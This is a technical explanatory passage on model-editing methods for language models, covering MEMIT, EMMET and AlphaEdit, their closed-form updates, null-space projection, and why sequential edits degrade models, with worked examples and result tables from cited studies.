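This version of the 2×2 example has 100 preserved keys, of which 99 are (0.6, 0.8) and one is (0, 1). The key (1, 0) should return (0, 1), but with λ = 1 its value moves only 64% of the way, to (0.36, 0.64). The later unit, ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5), stays at 0, although the full edit would raise it to 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the value moves 95% of the way and the unit reaches 0.4, but the edit leaks more, moving the value of the rare key (0, 1) by 0.99 instead of 0.67.

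The MEMIT paper found the same trade-off in GPT-J. Raising λ steadily improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalisation, with the best combined score at a weight of about 10,000 keys. The new facts can also interfere with each other. If two of them have the same key but different values, no matrix can satisfy both exactly, so least squares gives a value in between.

### One objective for ROME and MEMIT

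Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, point out that both methods balance the same two aims, preserving old values and storing new ones. ROME treats the second aim as an exact constraint and MEMIT treats it as an error to reduce. They then derive the missing combination, an exact constraint for a whole batch, and call it EMMET. With C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ, its formula is

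D = R(K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹

For one fact, EMMET's update is the same as ROME's. For more than one, the keys must be linearly independent, since otherwise the matrix K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁ has no inverse. In practice that matrix was often so close to singular that rounding errors became large, so EMMET adds 0.1 to each of its diagonal entries. With this change, the update no longer satisfies the constraint exactly. A standard matrix identity turns the modified formula into RK₁ᵀ(0.1K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, which is MEMIT's formula with λ = 0.1. As this equivalence suggests, EMMET and MEMIT performed very similarly in batches of up to 10,000 facts.

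They also compared ROME and MEMIT on 1,000 CounterFact facts, editing one fact at a time in a single layer. On GPT-J, both had an overall score of 92.3. On Llama 2 7B, ROME generalised to 96.7% of rewordings and MEMIT to 91.7%, while specificity was 80.8% for ROME and 82.8% for MEMIT. These results are consistent with MEMIT making a slightly smaller version of the same change.

Editing a single layer worked for batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J, but only 256 in Llama 2 7B. For larger batches, editing several layers improved the results for both GPT models but not for Llama 2.

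### Dividing a change among layers

In GPT-J, MEMIT edits the feed-forward blocks in layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first uses gradient descent to find a target z for layer 8's output hidden state at the last subject token. If the current hidden state there is h, the desired change is z − h. Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so any of the six can supply part of this change.

MEMIT edits the layers from lowest to highest. At each layer, it runs the prompts through the partly edited model to recompute the keys and h. It then divides the remaining gap z − h by the number of layers left to edit, including the current one, and applies the batch formula to that share. Layer 3 therefore receives a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 whatever is left.

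These shares are equal only if a change added at layer 3 reaches layer 8 unaltered, which is the method's linear assumption. The hidden state carries the change upwards, but the attention and feed-forward blocks in between take the altered hidden state as input, so their outputs change too. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) states the assumption and notes that a single pass often leaves the hidden state short of z.

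Suppose three layers must together close a gap of 6. If every change arrives unaltered, each layer adds 2. Now suppose the network cancels half of any change made before the last edited layer. The first layer's 2 arrives as 1 and leaves a gap of 5. The second layer adds 2.5, which arrives as 1.25, so the last layer has to add 3.75, nearly twice its planned share. Recomputing the gap after each edit corrects the total but leaves more of the change to the last layer. If that layer's least-squares update falls short, no later edit corrects the shortfall.

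The MEMIT paper aims to minimise the distance between z and the final h by optimising the changes to all the layers jointly. But the closed-form solution is optimal for one layer's share, given the keys when that layer is updated. One pass through the layers is not guaranteed to come close to the joint optimum.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, tested each layer's share separately on 200 CounterFact facts. Without changing the weights, they added the share to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and measured how much the new object's probability rose. In Llama 3, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the rise was close to 1 at the last edited layer, below 0.7 at every other layer and below 0.1 at the first. When they instead searched for a separate change at each layer, the rise was close to 1 at every layer.

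A fifth or a sixth of a change should not produce the answer by itself, so the low figures do not prove that changes are lost as they pass up through the layers. Li and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a practical test. They edited only the first and last of the usual layers, with a separate search for each, and performance improved by an average of 35.59% across 12 sequential-editing experiments. They also argue that an upper bound on the weight error grows with the number of earlier edits. That argument looks mistaken, because the growing quantity appears inside a matrix inverse, where it would tend to lower the bound.

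The blocks between the edited layers and the output can also strengthen an edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) traced how much each part of an edited model contributed to the new answer. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's five edited layers contributed only modestly more than before the edit, and most of the difference built up in the attention layers after them. ROME amplified the contribution of its single edited layer 35 times. The two methods had similarly strong overall effects on the answer.

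Because later layers respond nonlinearly, the combined effect of the updates can differ from the sum of their separate effects. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) examined a model that had kept its accuracy after MEMIT edits, but whose confidence had become a worse guide to which answers were right. The paper measures this damage with a dispersion ratio, which is 1 if editing changes nothing. The full update to five layers lowered the ratio to 0.62. Any one layer's update alone left it between 0.97 and 1.03, and undoing any one layer's update raised it only to between 0.79 and 0.85. The five separate effects sum to about 0.03, compared with 0.38 for the full update, so testing one layer at a time would have detected almost none of the damage.

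### Ten thousand facts in one batch

The MEMIT paper's main test wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J. MEMIT wrote them as one batch, while ROME wrote them one after another.

| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalisation | CounterFact specificity | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 26.4% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 69.6% | 24.1% |
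| ROME, in sequence | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 21.0% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT, one batch | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 96.7% | 26.6% |

MEMIT lost about ten points of specificity on CounterFact and otherwise did very well. It also worked on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, with 97.2% efficacy. ROME's row shows the chance pattern of a collapsed model. The comparison is not quite fair to ROME's formula, because this version had the coding error and because the two methods differ in the order of editing as well as in the mathematics. Most of MEMIT's running time went into the nonlinear part of the method, the search for 10,000 targets, which took about six and a half hours. The closed-form updates took less than an hour.

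### The same facts in sequence

Keeping a model up to date means editing it repeatedly as new facts arrive. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, used MEMIT to edit Llama 3 8B both in a single batch and sequentially. Batch editing still worked with 10,000 CounterFact facts, but sequential editing failed after about 2,000, with sharp drops in edit success and on a sentiment classification test.

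Much of this gap comes from the objective, which, like ROME's, has no term for the facts written in earlier steps. Its second term also penalises only the current step's change, so small changes to ordinary values can accumulate over many steps without ever incurring a large penalty. AlphaEdit and other later methods add the earlier keys to the formula.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tracked GPT-J's decline over up to 2,000 CounterFact edits, applied one at a time. The experiments repeatedly tested whether the model still knew the facts from earlier edits. They also measured how far the edited weights had moved from their original values and tested the model on four language tasks, such as judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases, with 200 examples each.

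The model forgot earlier edits in two phases. At first it lost them slowly, with MEMIT losing about a third as many as ROME. After roughly 1,400 MEMIT edits, it suddenly lost a large share of them, and the distance of the weights from their original values spiked at the same time. With ROME, the sudden loss came after anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits.

The two collapses had different causes. When the experimenters applied the edit that had broken a ROME-edited model to a fresh copy, it broke that copy too. This fits the coding error described in the previous section. With MEMIT, the final edit did not break a fresh copy. The earlier edits had made the edited model fragile.

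### Interference between edits

The gradual phase has a simple algebraic description. Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledge in Superposition*, applied ROME's formula n times and added up the changes. The value of any key q moves by

Σᵢ rᵢ · (kᵢᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

where kᵢ is the key of the i-th edit and rᵢ is the gap it had to close. Each term is the leakage of one ROME edit, as derived in the previous section. If q is itself the key of an edited fact, the sum runs only over the edits that came after it, so the oldest edits have the most interference to withstand.

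A term is zero if the two keys are orthogonal after whitening, which rescales key space so that ordinary text uses all directions equally. Hu and colleagues computed the fraction in the formula for every pair among 128 subjects in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. They found overlaps in every layer of every model, most of them close to zero but a few large. Larger models of the same family had less overlap, and later layers had more than early ones. They attribute the overlaps to superposition, in which a model stores more features than a space has dimensions, so some features must have directions that are not quite orthogonal.

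In the first layer of GPT-J, Hu and colleagues report a fraction of 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and also for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. An edit there to one member of a pair would apply fully to the other. They take this as a sign that the facts are closely related. A simpler explanation is that both names in each pair probably end in the same token, and a token's key in the first layer depends little on the words before it. MEMIT starts at layer 3 in GPT-J, where more context has reached the token.

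Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails, but the batch results are evidence against so strong a claim. The keys of 10,000 facts overlap just as much when MEMIT writes them together, but K₁K₁ᵀ then includes those overlaps, so the solution accounts for them. Overlap makes interference possible, and the interference accumulates when later edits ignore earlier keys. It may also accumulate more slowly than the linear growth they describe, because their measured overlaps average about zero, and the sum of independent terms with zero mean would grow only with the square root of the number of edits.

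### Growing weights

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to write 10,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B in 100 batches of 100. The norm of the edited matrices in layers 4 to 8 grew to more than ten times its original value, while the other matrices did not change.

Matrices with larger norms produce longer output vectors, and the model's final hidden state is the sum of what all the layers have added. Gupta and colleagues ran 30,000 Wikipedia passages through the model and compared the lengths of these contributions. Layer 8's feed-forward block accounted for about 1% of the total before editing and almost 40% afterwards. Together, the five edited layers accounted for 85%. Normalisation then scales the sum down, which makes the other layers' contributions much smaller. K₀ also comes from Wikipedia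 text, so the term meant to protect such text had failed to limit the cumulative change, even though it had kept the average change from each update small.

They call this effect "importance hacking", because an edited layer that outweighs the others can more easily make the model produce the new answer. To test the idea, they added a penalty on the size of the change, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the matrix being inverted. They also stopped the search for each target as soon as the new object became the most probable token, whereas the standard search continues well past that point. Unedited Llama 3 assigned an average probability of 49% to facts it had already learned, compared with 77% for facts written with MEMIT and 41% with early stopping.

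| Llama 3 8B, 10,000 edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| With early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| With size penalty | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% |
| With both (ENCORE) | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% |

With both changes, the model also kept its performance on six general language tasks. This supports their explanation but does not isolate the norm as the cause, because the penalty also limits every kind of leakage. The model was still damaged, since its specificity of 60.1% is far below the roughly 90% that unedited Llama 3 scores on CounterFact.

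Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that if no gap is longer than a fixed length c, each MEMIT edit adds at most c/(2√μ) to the norm of the weights, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ. The norm therefore grows at most linearly with the number of edits. But the assumption is doubtful in practice, because Liu and colleagues reported ever longer target values in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*.

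Li and Chu (2025), in *AdaEdit*, found that the norm of a MEMIT-edited matrix in Llama 2 7B rose slowly at first, from 116.6 to 121.7 after 100 edits, then sharply, to 6,307 after 500 and 9,291 after 1,000. The largest single entry rose from 0.70 to 199.8. With 500 edits, keeping only the largest 20% of each update's entries did not hurt overall editing performance, but it slowed the decline in performance as edits accumulated only slightly. Their method, AdaEdit, also reduces each update to its main rank-one pieces before making them sparse. After 3,000 edits on Llama 3 8B, it had 97.3% efficacy and 68.2% specificity, compared with 27.5% and 14.1% for MEMIT.

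### Why editing scores missed the decline

Early evaluations mostly tested one edit on a fresh copy of the model, or one large batch, so they could not reveal damage that accumulates over successive edits. Even in sequential tests, efficacy measured right after each edit covers only the newest fact. ROME's efficacy stayed near 100% up to the breaking point, while specificity fell steadily and the model forgot earlier edits. If importance hacking is real, it biases efficacy further, because the growth that weakens the rest of the model also helps the latest edit succeed.

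General benchmarks revealed damage that efficacy scores did not show. Li and Chu found that 5,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B reduced its scores on five benchmarks to zero, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which it had scored 69.3%. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers.

But benchmarks can miss damage too. In the 2024 forgetting experiments, MEMIT-edited GPT-J kept its scores on the four language tasks while it was losing earlier edits. GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before its sudden collapse. Neither re-testing old edits nor running a few benchmarks would have been enough on its own to catch the damage in both models.

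## AlphaEdit: confining edits to the null space of preserved keys

MEMIT protects ordinary text with a penalty, so each batch of edits still slightly changes the values of the preserved keys, and these changes add up over many batches. AlphaEdit tries to reduce them to zero by restricting every update to the null space of the preserved keys, the directions of key space in which those keys have no component. If each update has exactly no effect on a key, their sum has none either, so in principle the protection holds for any number of edits.

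### Origins in continual learning

The technique comes from continual learning, where a network trains on a series of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced Adam-NSCL. At each linear layer, this method collects the input vectors that the old tasks' data produce, then projects the weight change at every training step onto directions orthogonal to these vectors.

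Wang and colleagues prove that if every change has exactly zero effect on those inputs, the network's outputs on the old data stay the same. The proof is the layer-by-layer argument given earlier for edits to several layers. The first layer's input is the data, which training cannot alter, so its output stays the same, and so do the input and output of each later layer.

Real data rarely leave any direction completely unused, so Wang and colleagues also accept directions that the old inputs use only slightly, up to a multiple a of the smallest usage found in that layer. Raising a gives the network more room to learn but also makes it forget more. On a series of 25 image-classification tasks, the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks rose from 6.05 to 11.57 points when a went from 10 to 50. The proof covers only linear layers, so they protected the trainable parameters of the normalisation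 layers with an ordinary penalty.

### Building the projector

Fang and colleagues apply the same projection to closed-form edits. They start from K₀, which has 100,000 columns, but work with the smaller square matrix K₀K₀ᵀ. In Llama 3 8B, a key has 14,336 entries, so this matrix is 14,336 × 14,336.

Replacing K₀ with K₀K₀ᵀ preserves the left null space. If a direction x satisfies xᵀK₀ = 0, then xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0. Conversely, if xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, multiplying on the right by x gives ‖K₀ᵀx‖² = 0, so every preserved key is orthogonal to x.

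A symmetric matrix such as K₀K₀ᵀ has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that it only stretches, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of all the preserved keys along that direction, and it is zero exactly when none of them uses the direction. Let the columns of Û be the unit eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. The projector is

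P = ÛÛᵀ

Since ÛᵀK₀ = 0, it follows that PK₀ = 0, and for any matrix Δ

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

This equation is AlphaEdit's theorem. It holds for any Δ, so the editor can choose Δ purely to write the new facts. P doesn't depend on those facts, so it only needs to be computed once per edited layer. Fang and colleagues report that a batch of 100 CounterFact edits on Llama 3 took 223.24 seconds with AlphaEdit and 222.51 seconds with MEMIT.

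### The full update

K₁ and R = V₁ − WK₁ are the new facts' keys and gaps, as in MEMIT, and Kₚ holds the keys of facts from earlier edits. AlphaEdit chooses Δ to minimise

‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term is the same as in MEMIT. The second limits the size of the update, and the third limits how much it disturbs earlier edits. MEMIT's term for K₀ has gone, because the projection takes over its job. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero, and using Pᵀ = P and P² = P, gives

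(ΔPK₁ − R)K₁ᵀP + ΔP + ΔPKₚKₚᵀP = 0

and collecting the terms in ΔP gives the update

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists, because the eigenvalues of KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP are never negative and adding I raises each of them by one.

Earlier edits get weaker protection than the preserved keys because the third term only keeps the disturbance to them small. Fang and colleagues nevertheless describe previously updated knowledge as unaffected. Their derivation of that term also assumes that every earlier edit reached its target value exactly (WKₚ = Vₚ). The size penalty generally stops edits short of their targets, so the term preserves the value each earlier edit reached, including any shortfall.

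For a single fact with key k and gap r, and no earlier edits, the update reduces to

ΔP = r(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²)

The edit closes a fraction ‖Pk‖²/(1 + ‖Pk‖²) of the gap, so a fact is easy to edit if its key k has a large component Pk in the null space, and impossible to edit if it has none.

In the 2×2 example, suppose that (0.6, 0.8) is the only preserved key. AlphaEdit leaves its value exactly unchanged, but the value for the edited key (1, 0) moves only 39% of the way to its target (0, 1), reaching (0.61, 0.39). This is not enough to switch on the later unit, ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5), which stays at 0 for that key. The value for the unprotected key (0, 1) also moves, to about (0.29, 0.71), and the later unit drops from 0.5 to 0 for that key. A smaller weight on the size penalty would bring the edited key's value closer to its target but move the unprotected key's value further from its original.

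### When the guarantee reaches the output

Fang and colleagues derive the equation (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, which means that one edited matrix returns the same values as before for the preserved keys K₀. They also claim to prove that the edited model's output stays the same when a user asks about preserved knowledge, but the layer-by-layer argument extends the equation to the model's output only under certain conditions.

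The directions in P must have eigenvalues of exactly zero, and the prompt's key at every token position must lie in the span of K₀, meaning it is a weighted sum of preserved keys. If the model writes a longer answer, each token it generates produces another key, and the guarantee holds only while those keys are also in the span.

AlphaEdit changes several matrices (those in layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3), so the conditions have to hold at each of them. If the edit at layer 4 even slightly changes the output for preserved keys, the keys at layer 5 shift and may leave the span that layer's projector was built for.

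The theorem gives no guarantee for a prompt that fails any of these conditions. It also gives no bound that grows with the distance from the sample, although one could derive such a bound from the size of the update.

Which positions the guarantee covers therefore depends on where K₀ comes from. Fang and colleagues describe it as 100,000 Wikipedia triples, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, and they cite MEMIT for the procedure. The MEMIT paper instead describes sampling keys from running text. If K₀ contained only keys from the subjects of triples, the guarantee would not cover the other positions in a preserved prompt. Keys from running text cover all kinds of positions, but they are still a sample. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) likewise describes the projector as approximate because the null space comes from a finite set of keys.

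### The 0.01 cut-off

K₀K₀ᵀ is unlikely to have eigenvalues that are exactly zero. With 100,000 varied keys in a space of 14,336 dimensions, one would expect the keys to use every direction at least slightly. ROME's formula also inverts a multiple of K₀K₀ᵀ, and an invertible matrix has no zero eigenvalues. Without any zero eigenvalues, P would be the zero matrix, and AlphaEdit could not change anything.

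In a footnote, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so they keep every direction whose eigenvalue is no more than 0.01. This changes the kind of guarantee. If uᵢ are the directions kept and λᵢ their eigenvalues, the leakage over the preserved keys is

‖ΔPK₀‖² = Σᵢ λᵢ‖Δuᵢ‖² ≤ 0.01 · ‖ΔP‖²

The exact equation has become a bound on a sum of squared errors, and the bound loosens as the accumulated update grows. The preserved values can now change, and later layers can amplify that change. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) identifies this leakage as a general weakness of null-space editors.

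The 2×2 example shows how a preserved key can lose its protection. Suppose again that 99 of the 100 preserved keys are (0.6, 0.8) and one is (0, 1). Together they span the plane, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector and no edit is possible. But if we divide K₀K₀ᵀ by the number of keys, as ROME does, the smaller eigenvalue is 0.0036, which is below the cut-off, so its direction counts as unused. The edit can then proceed and changes the rare key's value by 0.41, enough to turn off the later unit for that key. The average squared change over all 100 keys is only 0.0017.

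Without the division, the eigenvalue would be 0.36 and the cut-off would block the edit. A fixed threshold of 0.01 therefore blocks different edits depending on how K₀K₀ᵀ is scaled. Fang and colleagues write the matrix as an undivided sum in their formulas.

### The original results

Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 edits to three models in successive batches of 100. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit far outperformed the other methods that change weights. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, according to NUS Computing's *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects*.

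| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 edits | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalisation | CounterFact specificity | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.85% | 10.58% | 89.48% | 36.99% | 31.89% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.33% | 67.79% | 46.63% | 30.48% | 15.49% |
| MEMIT | 65.65% | 64.65% | 51.56% | 34.62% | 18.49% |
| RECT | 66.05% | 63.62% | 61.41% | 86.05% | 31.67% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.90% | 94.22% | 67.88% | 94.47% | 32.55% |

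AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT was largest where MEMIT had already broken down. On GPT-J, MEMIT still had 98.55% efficacy on CounterFact, compared with 99.75% for AlphaEdit, and the main difference was in specificity, 63.64% compared with 75.48%. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT had 94.70% efficacy and 60.50% specificity, compared with 99.50% and 66.39% for AlphaEdit.

Fang and colleagues report that AlphaEdit improved efficacy on Llama 3 by 32.85 points over the best baseline. They measured this gap against RECT, although fine-tuning had higher efficacy than RECT in the same table, with specificity below 50%.

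AlphaEdit differs from the original MEMIT in both the projection and the term for earlier edits, so this comparison can't show how much the projection contributed. In a more direct test, Fang and colleagues added only the projection code to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT. These methods improved by an average of 28.24% on editing scores and 42.65% on tests of general ability.

The edited Llama 3 also kept its original performance on six language tasks after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, whereas the other methods' scores were approaching zero after 2,000. This is strong evidence that the projection limits damage, even though the theorem's conditions don't hold exactly.

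AlphaEdit generalised less well on two other models, Gemma and phi-1.5, where its edits carried over to 67.83% and 65.12% of CounterFact rewordings, still more than with MEMIT or RECT. On a set of recent Wikipedia facts, its edit success was 96.10%, but Fang and colleagues had filtered out samples that produced hidden states with abnormally large norms during editing. They warned that forcing these edits could destabilise the model. AlphaEdit finds its target values with the same kind of gradient search that ROME and MEMIT use, and its projection doesn't prevent that search from producing a very large target.

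Fang and colleagues also compared the hidden states of 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits. They reduced the vectors to two dimensions and found that the two clouds of points largely overlapped, with much less shift than under other methods. This supports the claim of limited damage, but it doesn't show that each vector stayed exactly where it was, as the theorem predicts for covered prompts, because the clouds can overlap even if many points have moved.

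### Why specificity fell

On CounterFact, Llama 3's specificity fell from 89.48% to 67.88%. If every neighbourhood prompt had met the theorem's conditions, no answers would have changed and specificity would have stayed at 89.48%. The fall of 21.6 points means that the answers to at least 21.6% of those prompts changed, so at least one condition failed for each of them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only prompts that meet all its conditions.

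The neighbours are also particularly likely to be affected, since CounterFact's designers chose them for their closeness to the edited subject. By the single-edit formula, the value for a neighbour's key q changes by

r · (qᵀPk) / (1 + ‖Pk‖²)

so what matters is the overlap between the two keys inside the null space. An edit can only work if k has a component there, and an efficacy of 98.90% implies that nearly all the edited subjects did. These subjects are ordinary names, many of them from Wikipedia. Other names of the same kind presumably have such components too, and wherever these point in similar directions, the edit spills over. The projector cannot distinguish a name that the editor wants to change from one that K₀ happens not to cover.

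An experiment with smaller samples fits this explanation. Fang and colleagues recomputed the projector for Llama 3 from smaller fractions of the data. With a tenth of the data, efficacy was still 95.21%, but specificity had dropped from 67.88% to 56.12%. If each triple supplies one key, as the paper describes, the reduced sample has only 10,000 keys in 14,336 dimensions, which leaves at least 4,336 directions with eigenvalues of exactly zero. The sample was therefore easiest to protect exactly at the setting where neighbouring facts suffered most. The results for the two GPT models support the same explanation, though their scores for a tenth and a fifth of the data are suspiciously identical in several places.

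In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) independently reran the official code on Llama 3 and obtained 99.25% efficacy and 68.96% specificity, so both the high success rate and the loss of specificity are reproducible. They describe the guarantee as applying only to a fixed snapshot of preserved knowledge.

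## AlphaEdit retested: leakage, regularisation and 10,000 edits

AlphaEdit's good results at 2,000 edits don't establish whether the projection causes them or whether they hold with more edits. Three studies from 2026 examined these questions. Liu and colleagues, who introduced a successor called BetaEdit, measured how much AlphaEdit changes the values of the preserved keys. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) switched off the projection to see what it contributed. Suresh and Hariharan reran the original experiments, then extended them to newer models and to 10,000 edits.

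Their scores aren't directly comparable, because the studies edited different models, in different batch sizes, and counted success differently.

| | Main models | Edits in sequence | Facts per batch | An edit succeeds if the new object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B, GPT-J | up to 10,000 | 1 | is the model's top answer |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Olmo 3 7B | about 1,000 | 100 | is more probable than the old one |
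| Suresh and Hariharan | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-J, GPT-2 XL | up to 10,000 | 100 | is more probable than the old one |

### Leakage over 2,000 edits

Liu and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B and tracked the leakage ‖(W + D)K₀ − WK₀‖, where W is the original matrix and D is the sum of all updates so far. With an exact null space the leakage would stay at zero. Instead it grew as edits accumulated, and it was often larger than MEMIT's. The cause they identify is the cut-off, which AlphaEdit needs because K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank, with no eigenvalue of exactly zero. (They give the cut-off as 0.02, whereas Fang and colleagues give 0.01.)

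AlphaEdit leaks more than MEMIT, even though MEMIT never aimed for zero leakage. The two methods' penalties explain how this can happen. Let C be K₀K₀ᵀ divided by the number of preserved keys N, and let c be the eigenvalue of C for a direction u. The value of c measures how heavily ordinary text uses that direction on average. With its default weight of 15,000 keys, MEMIT penalises an update D by 15,000 · c · ‖Du‖² in that direction. AlphaEdit blocks the direction completely if c is above the cut-off, but otherwise applies only the size penalty, ‖Du‖².

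At c = 0.01, MEMIT's penalty is 150 times as heavy as AlphaEdit's. AlphaEdit's penalty is heavier only where c is below 1/15,000. So AlphaEdit fully protects the few directions that ordinary text uses most, but it protects many slightly used directions less than MEMIT does.

### What the cut-off guarantees

For a projected update D and a cut-off τ on the eigenvalues of C, the previous section's bound limits the mean squared leakage to τ · ‖D‖². AlphaEdit uses the same projector for every edit, so the bound also holds for the sum of 2,000 updates, but it then depends on the norm of that sum, which the projector does not limit. Liu and colleagues' measure is the square root of the squared errors summed over all N keys, so it can reach √(Nτ) · ‖D‖. With 100,000 keys and a cut-off of 0.02, that is about 45 times the norm of the total update.

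In the 2×2 example with 99 common keys and one rare one, the squared norm of AlphaEdit's update is 0.48. With τ = 0.01, the bound on mean squared leakage is 0.0048, and the actual value is 0.0017. Reducing the weight of the size penalty from 1 to 0.001, with the same projector, raises the squared norm to 3.1 and the mean squared leakage to 0.011. The rare key's value then moves by 1.05 instead of 0.41.

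All of this assumes that the cut-off applies to the average C, although Fang and colleagues' formulas use the undivided sum K₀K₀ᵀ. If the code summed over 100,000 keys, a direction would fall below a cut-off of 0.01 only if its average use was below 10⁻⁷. ROME's code computes an average. AlphaEdit's apparently does too, since Yang and colleagues found that only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions at one of Llama 3's edited layers exceeded the cut-off.

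### Switching the projector off

A projector that removes only a few dozen of 14,336 directions is almost the identity matrix, and Yang and colleagues take this as a first sign that it does little. This is weak evidence on its own, because the removed directions are the ones along which keys from ordinary text have their largest components on average. If one direction had an eigenvalue of 100 and each of the others 0.001, removing that one direction would leave the projector close to the identity but protect 87% of the average squared length of the preserved keys.

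Their second test is more convincing. They ran AlphaEdit on Llama 3 with and without the projector, keeping everything else the same, at a range of strengths of the size penalty. Over most of the range, the two versions had nearly the same efficacy, generalisation and specificity.

A control experiment in the same paper suggests that the projector has some effect. FisherEdit, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, penalises changes to each weight according to its estimated importance. To check that the importance estimates mattered, they also ran it with the same importance for every weight, which turns it into AlphaEdit without a projector. The results below compare this version with the real AlphaEdit at the same penalty weight of 0.001.

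| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With projector | 99.90% | 90.77% | 74.95% |
| Without projector | 99.90% | 91.02% | 72.22% |

These are single runs, but when Yang and colleagues reshuffled the edits three times, AlphaEdit's specificity had a standard deviation of only 0.30 points, so a gap of 2.7 points is probably real. The gain is modest for the computation required, since building the projectors took 10.8 hours on one graphics card and the 1,000 edits took about half an hour.

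One plausible reason that removing the most heavily used directions helps so little is that AlphaEdit's term for earlier edits, ‖DKₚ‖², already penalises changes along them after the first few batches. The keys of edited facts presumably share these directions with ordinary text.

Yang and colleagues also tried lower cut-offs, so that the projector removed more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply, evidently because the removed directions also contain parts of the edited subjects' keys. The closed-form update can act only through the part of a key that remains after projection, so removing more directions protects neighbouring facts but also blocks more of the edit.

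### How much regularisation is enough?

Yang and colleagues kept the projector fixed and varied the weight λ of the size penalty from 10⁻⁵ to 10 on Llama 3, and found a large jump in all three scores. They conclude that regularisation, not projection, is the main control. Their results support a narrower claim, because the scores collapse at the very weak end of the range and change little between λ = 0.001 and λ = 1.

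| Average of the three scores | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.73 | 88.47 | 88.51 | 88.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.84 | 77.32 | 77.09 | 75.76 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 82.69 | 82.97 | 82.98 | 83.10 |

The paper reports that the average moves by at most 0.81 points over this range, but its figures for Qwen2.5 differ by 1.56 points. On Llama 3, weakening the penalty a thousandfold raised specificity slightly, from 73.25% to 74.95%. Below that level the updates became unstable. Their size spiked sharply but temporarily at λ = 10⁻⁴, and at 10⁻⁵ it grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on. AlphaEdit needs some regularisation, but the exact amount matters little once there is enough, at least for 1,000 edits.

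A short calculation shows what the penalty guarantees. Take one fact with key k and gap r, and leave out the projector, which would only replace k with Pk. Let A = KₚKₚᵀ + λI and s = kᵀA⁻¹k. The update is

D = r · kᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + s)

No eigenvalue of A is below λ, so ‖A⁻¹k‖ is at most √(s/λ). Since √s/(1 + s) is never more than ½,

‖D‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / (2√λ)

With λ = 1, an update can be at most half as large as the gap it closes. With λ = 0.001, the limit is 16 times the gap, and with λ = 10⁻⁵ it is 158 times. Larger updates allow more leakage under the bound above and also change the values of keys outside K₀. They lead to still larger updates if new target values lengthen as the weights grow, as *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* found for MEMIT.

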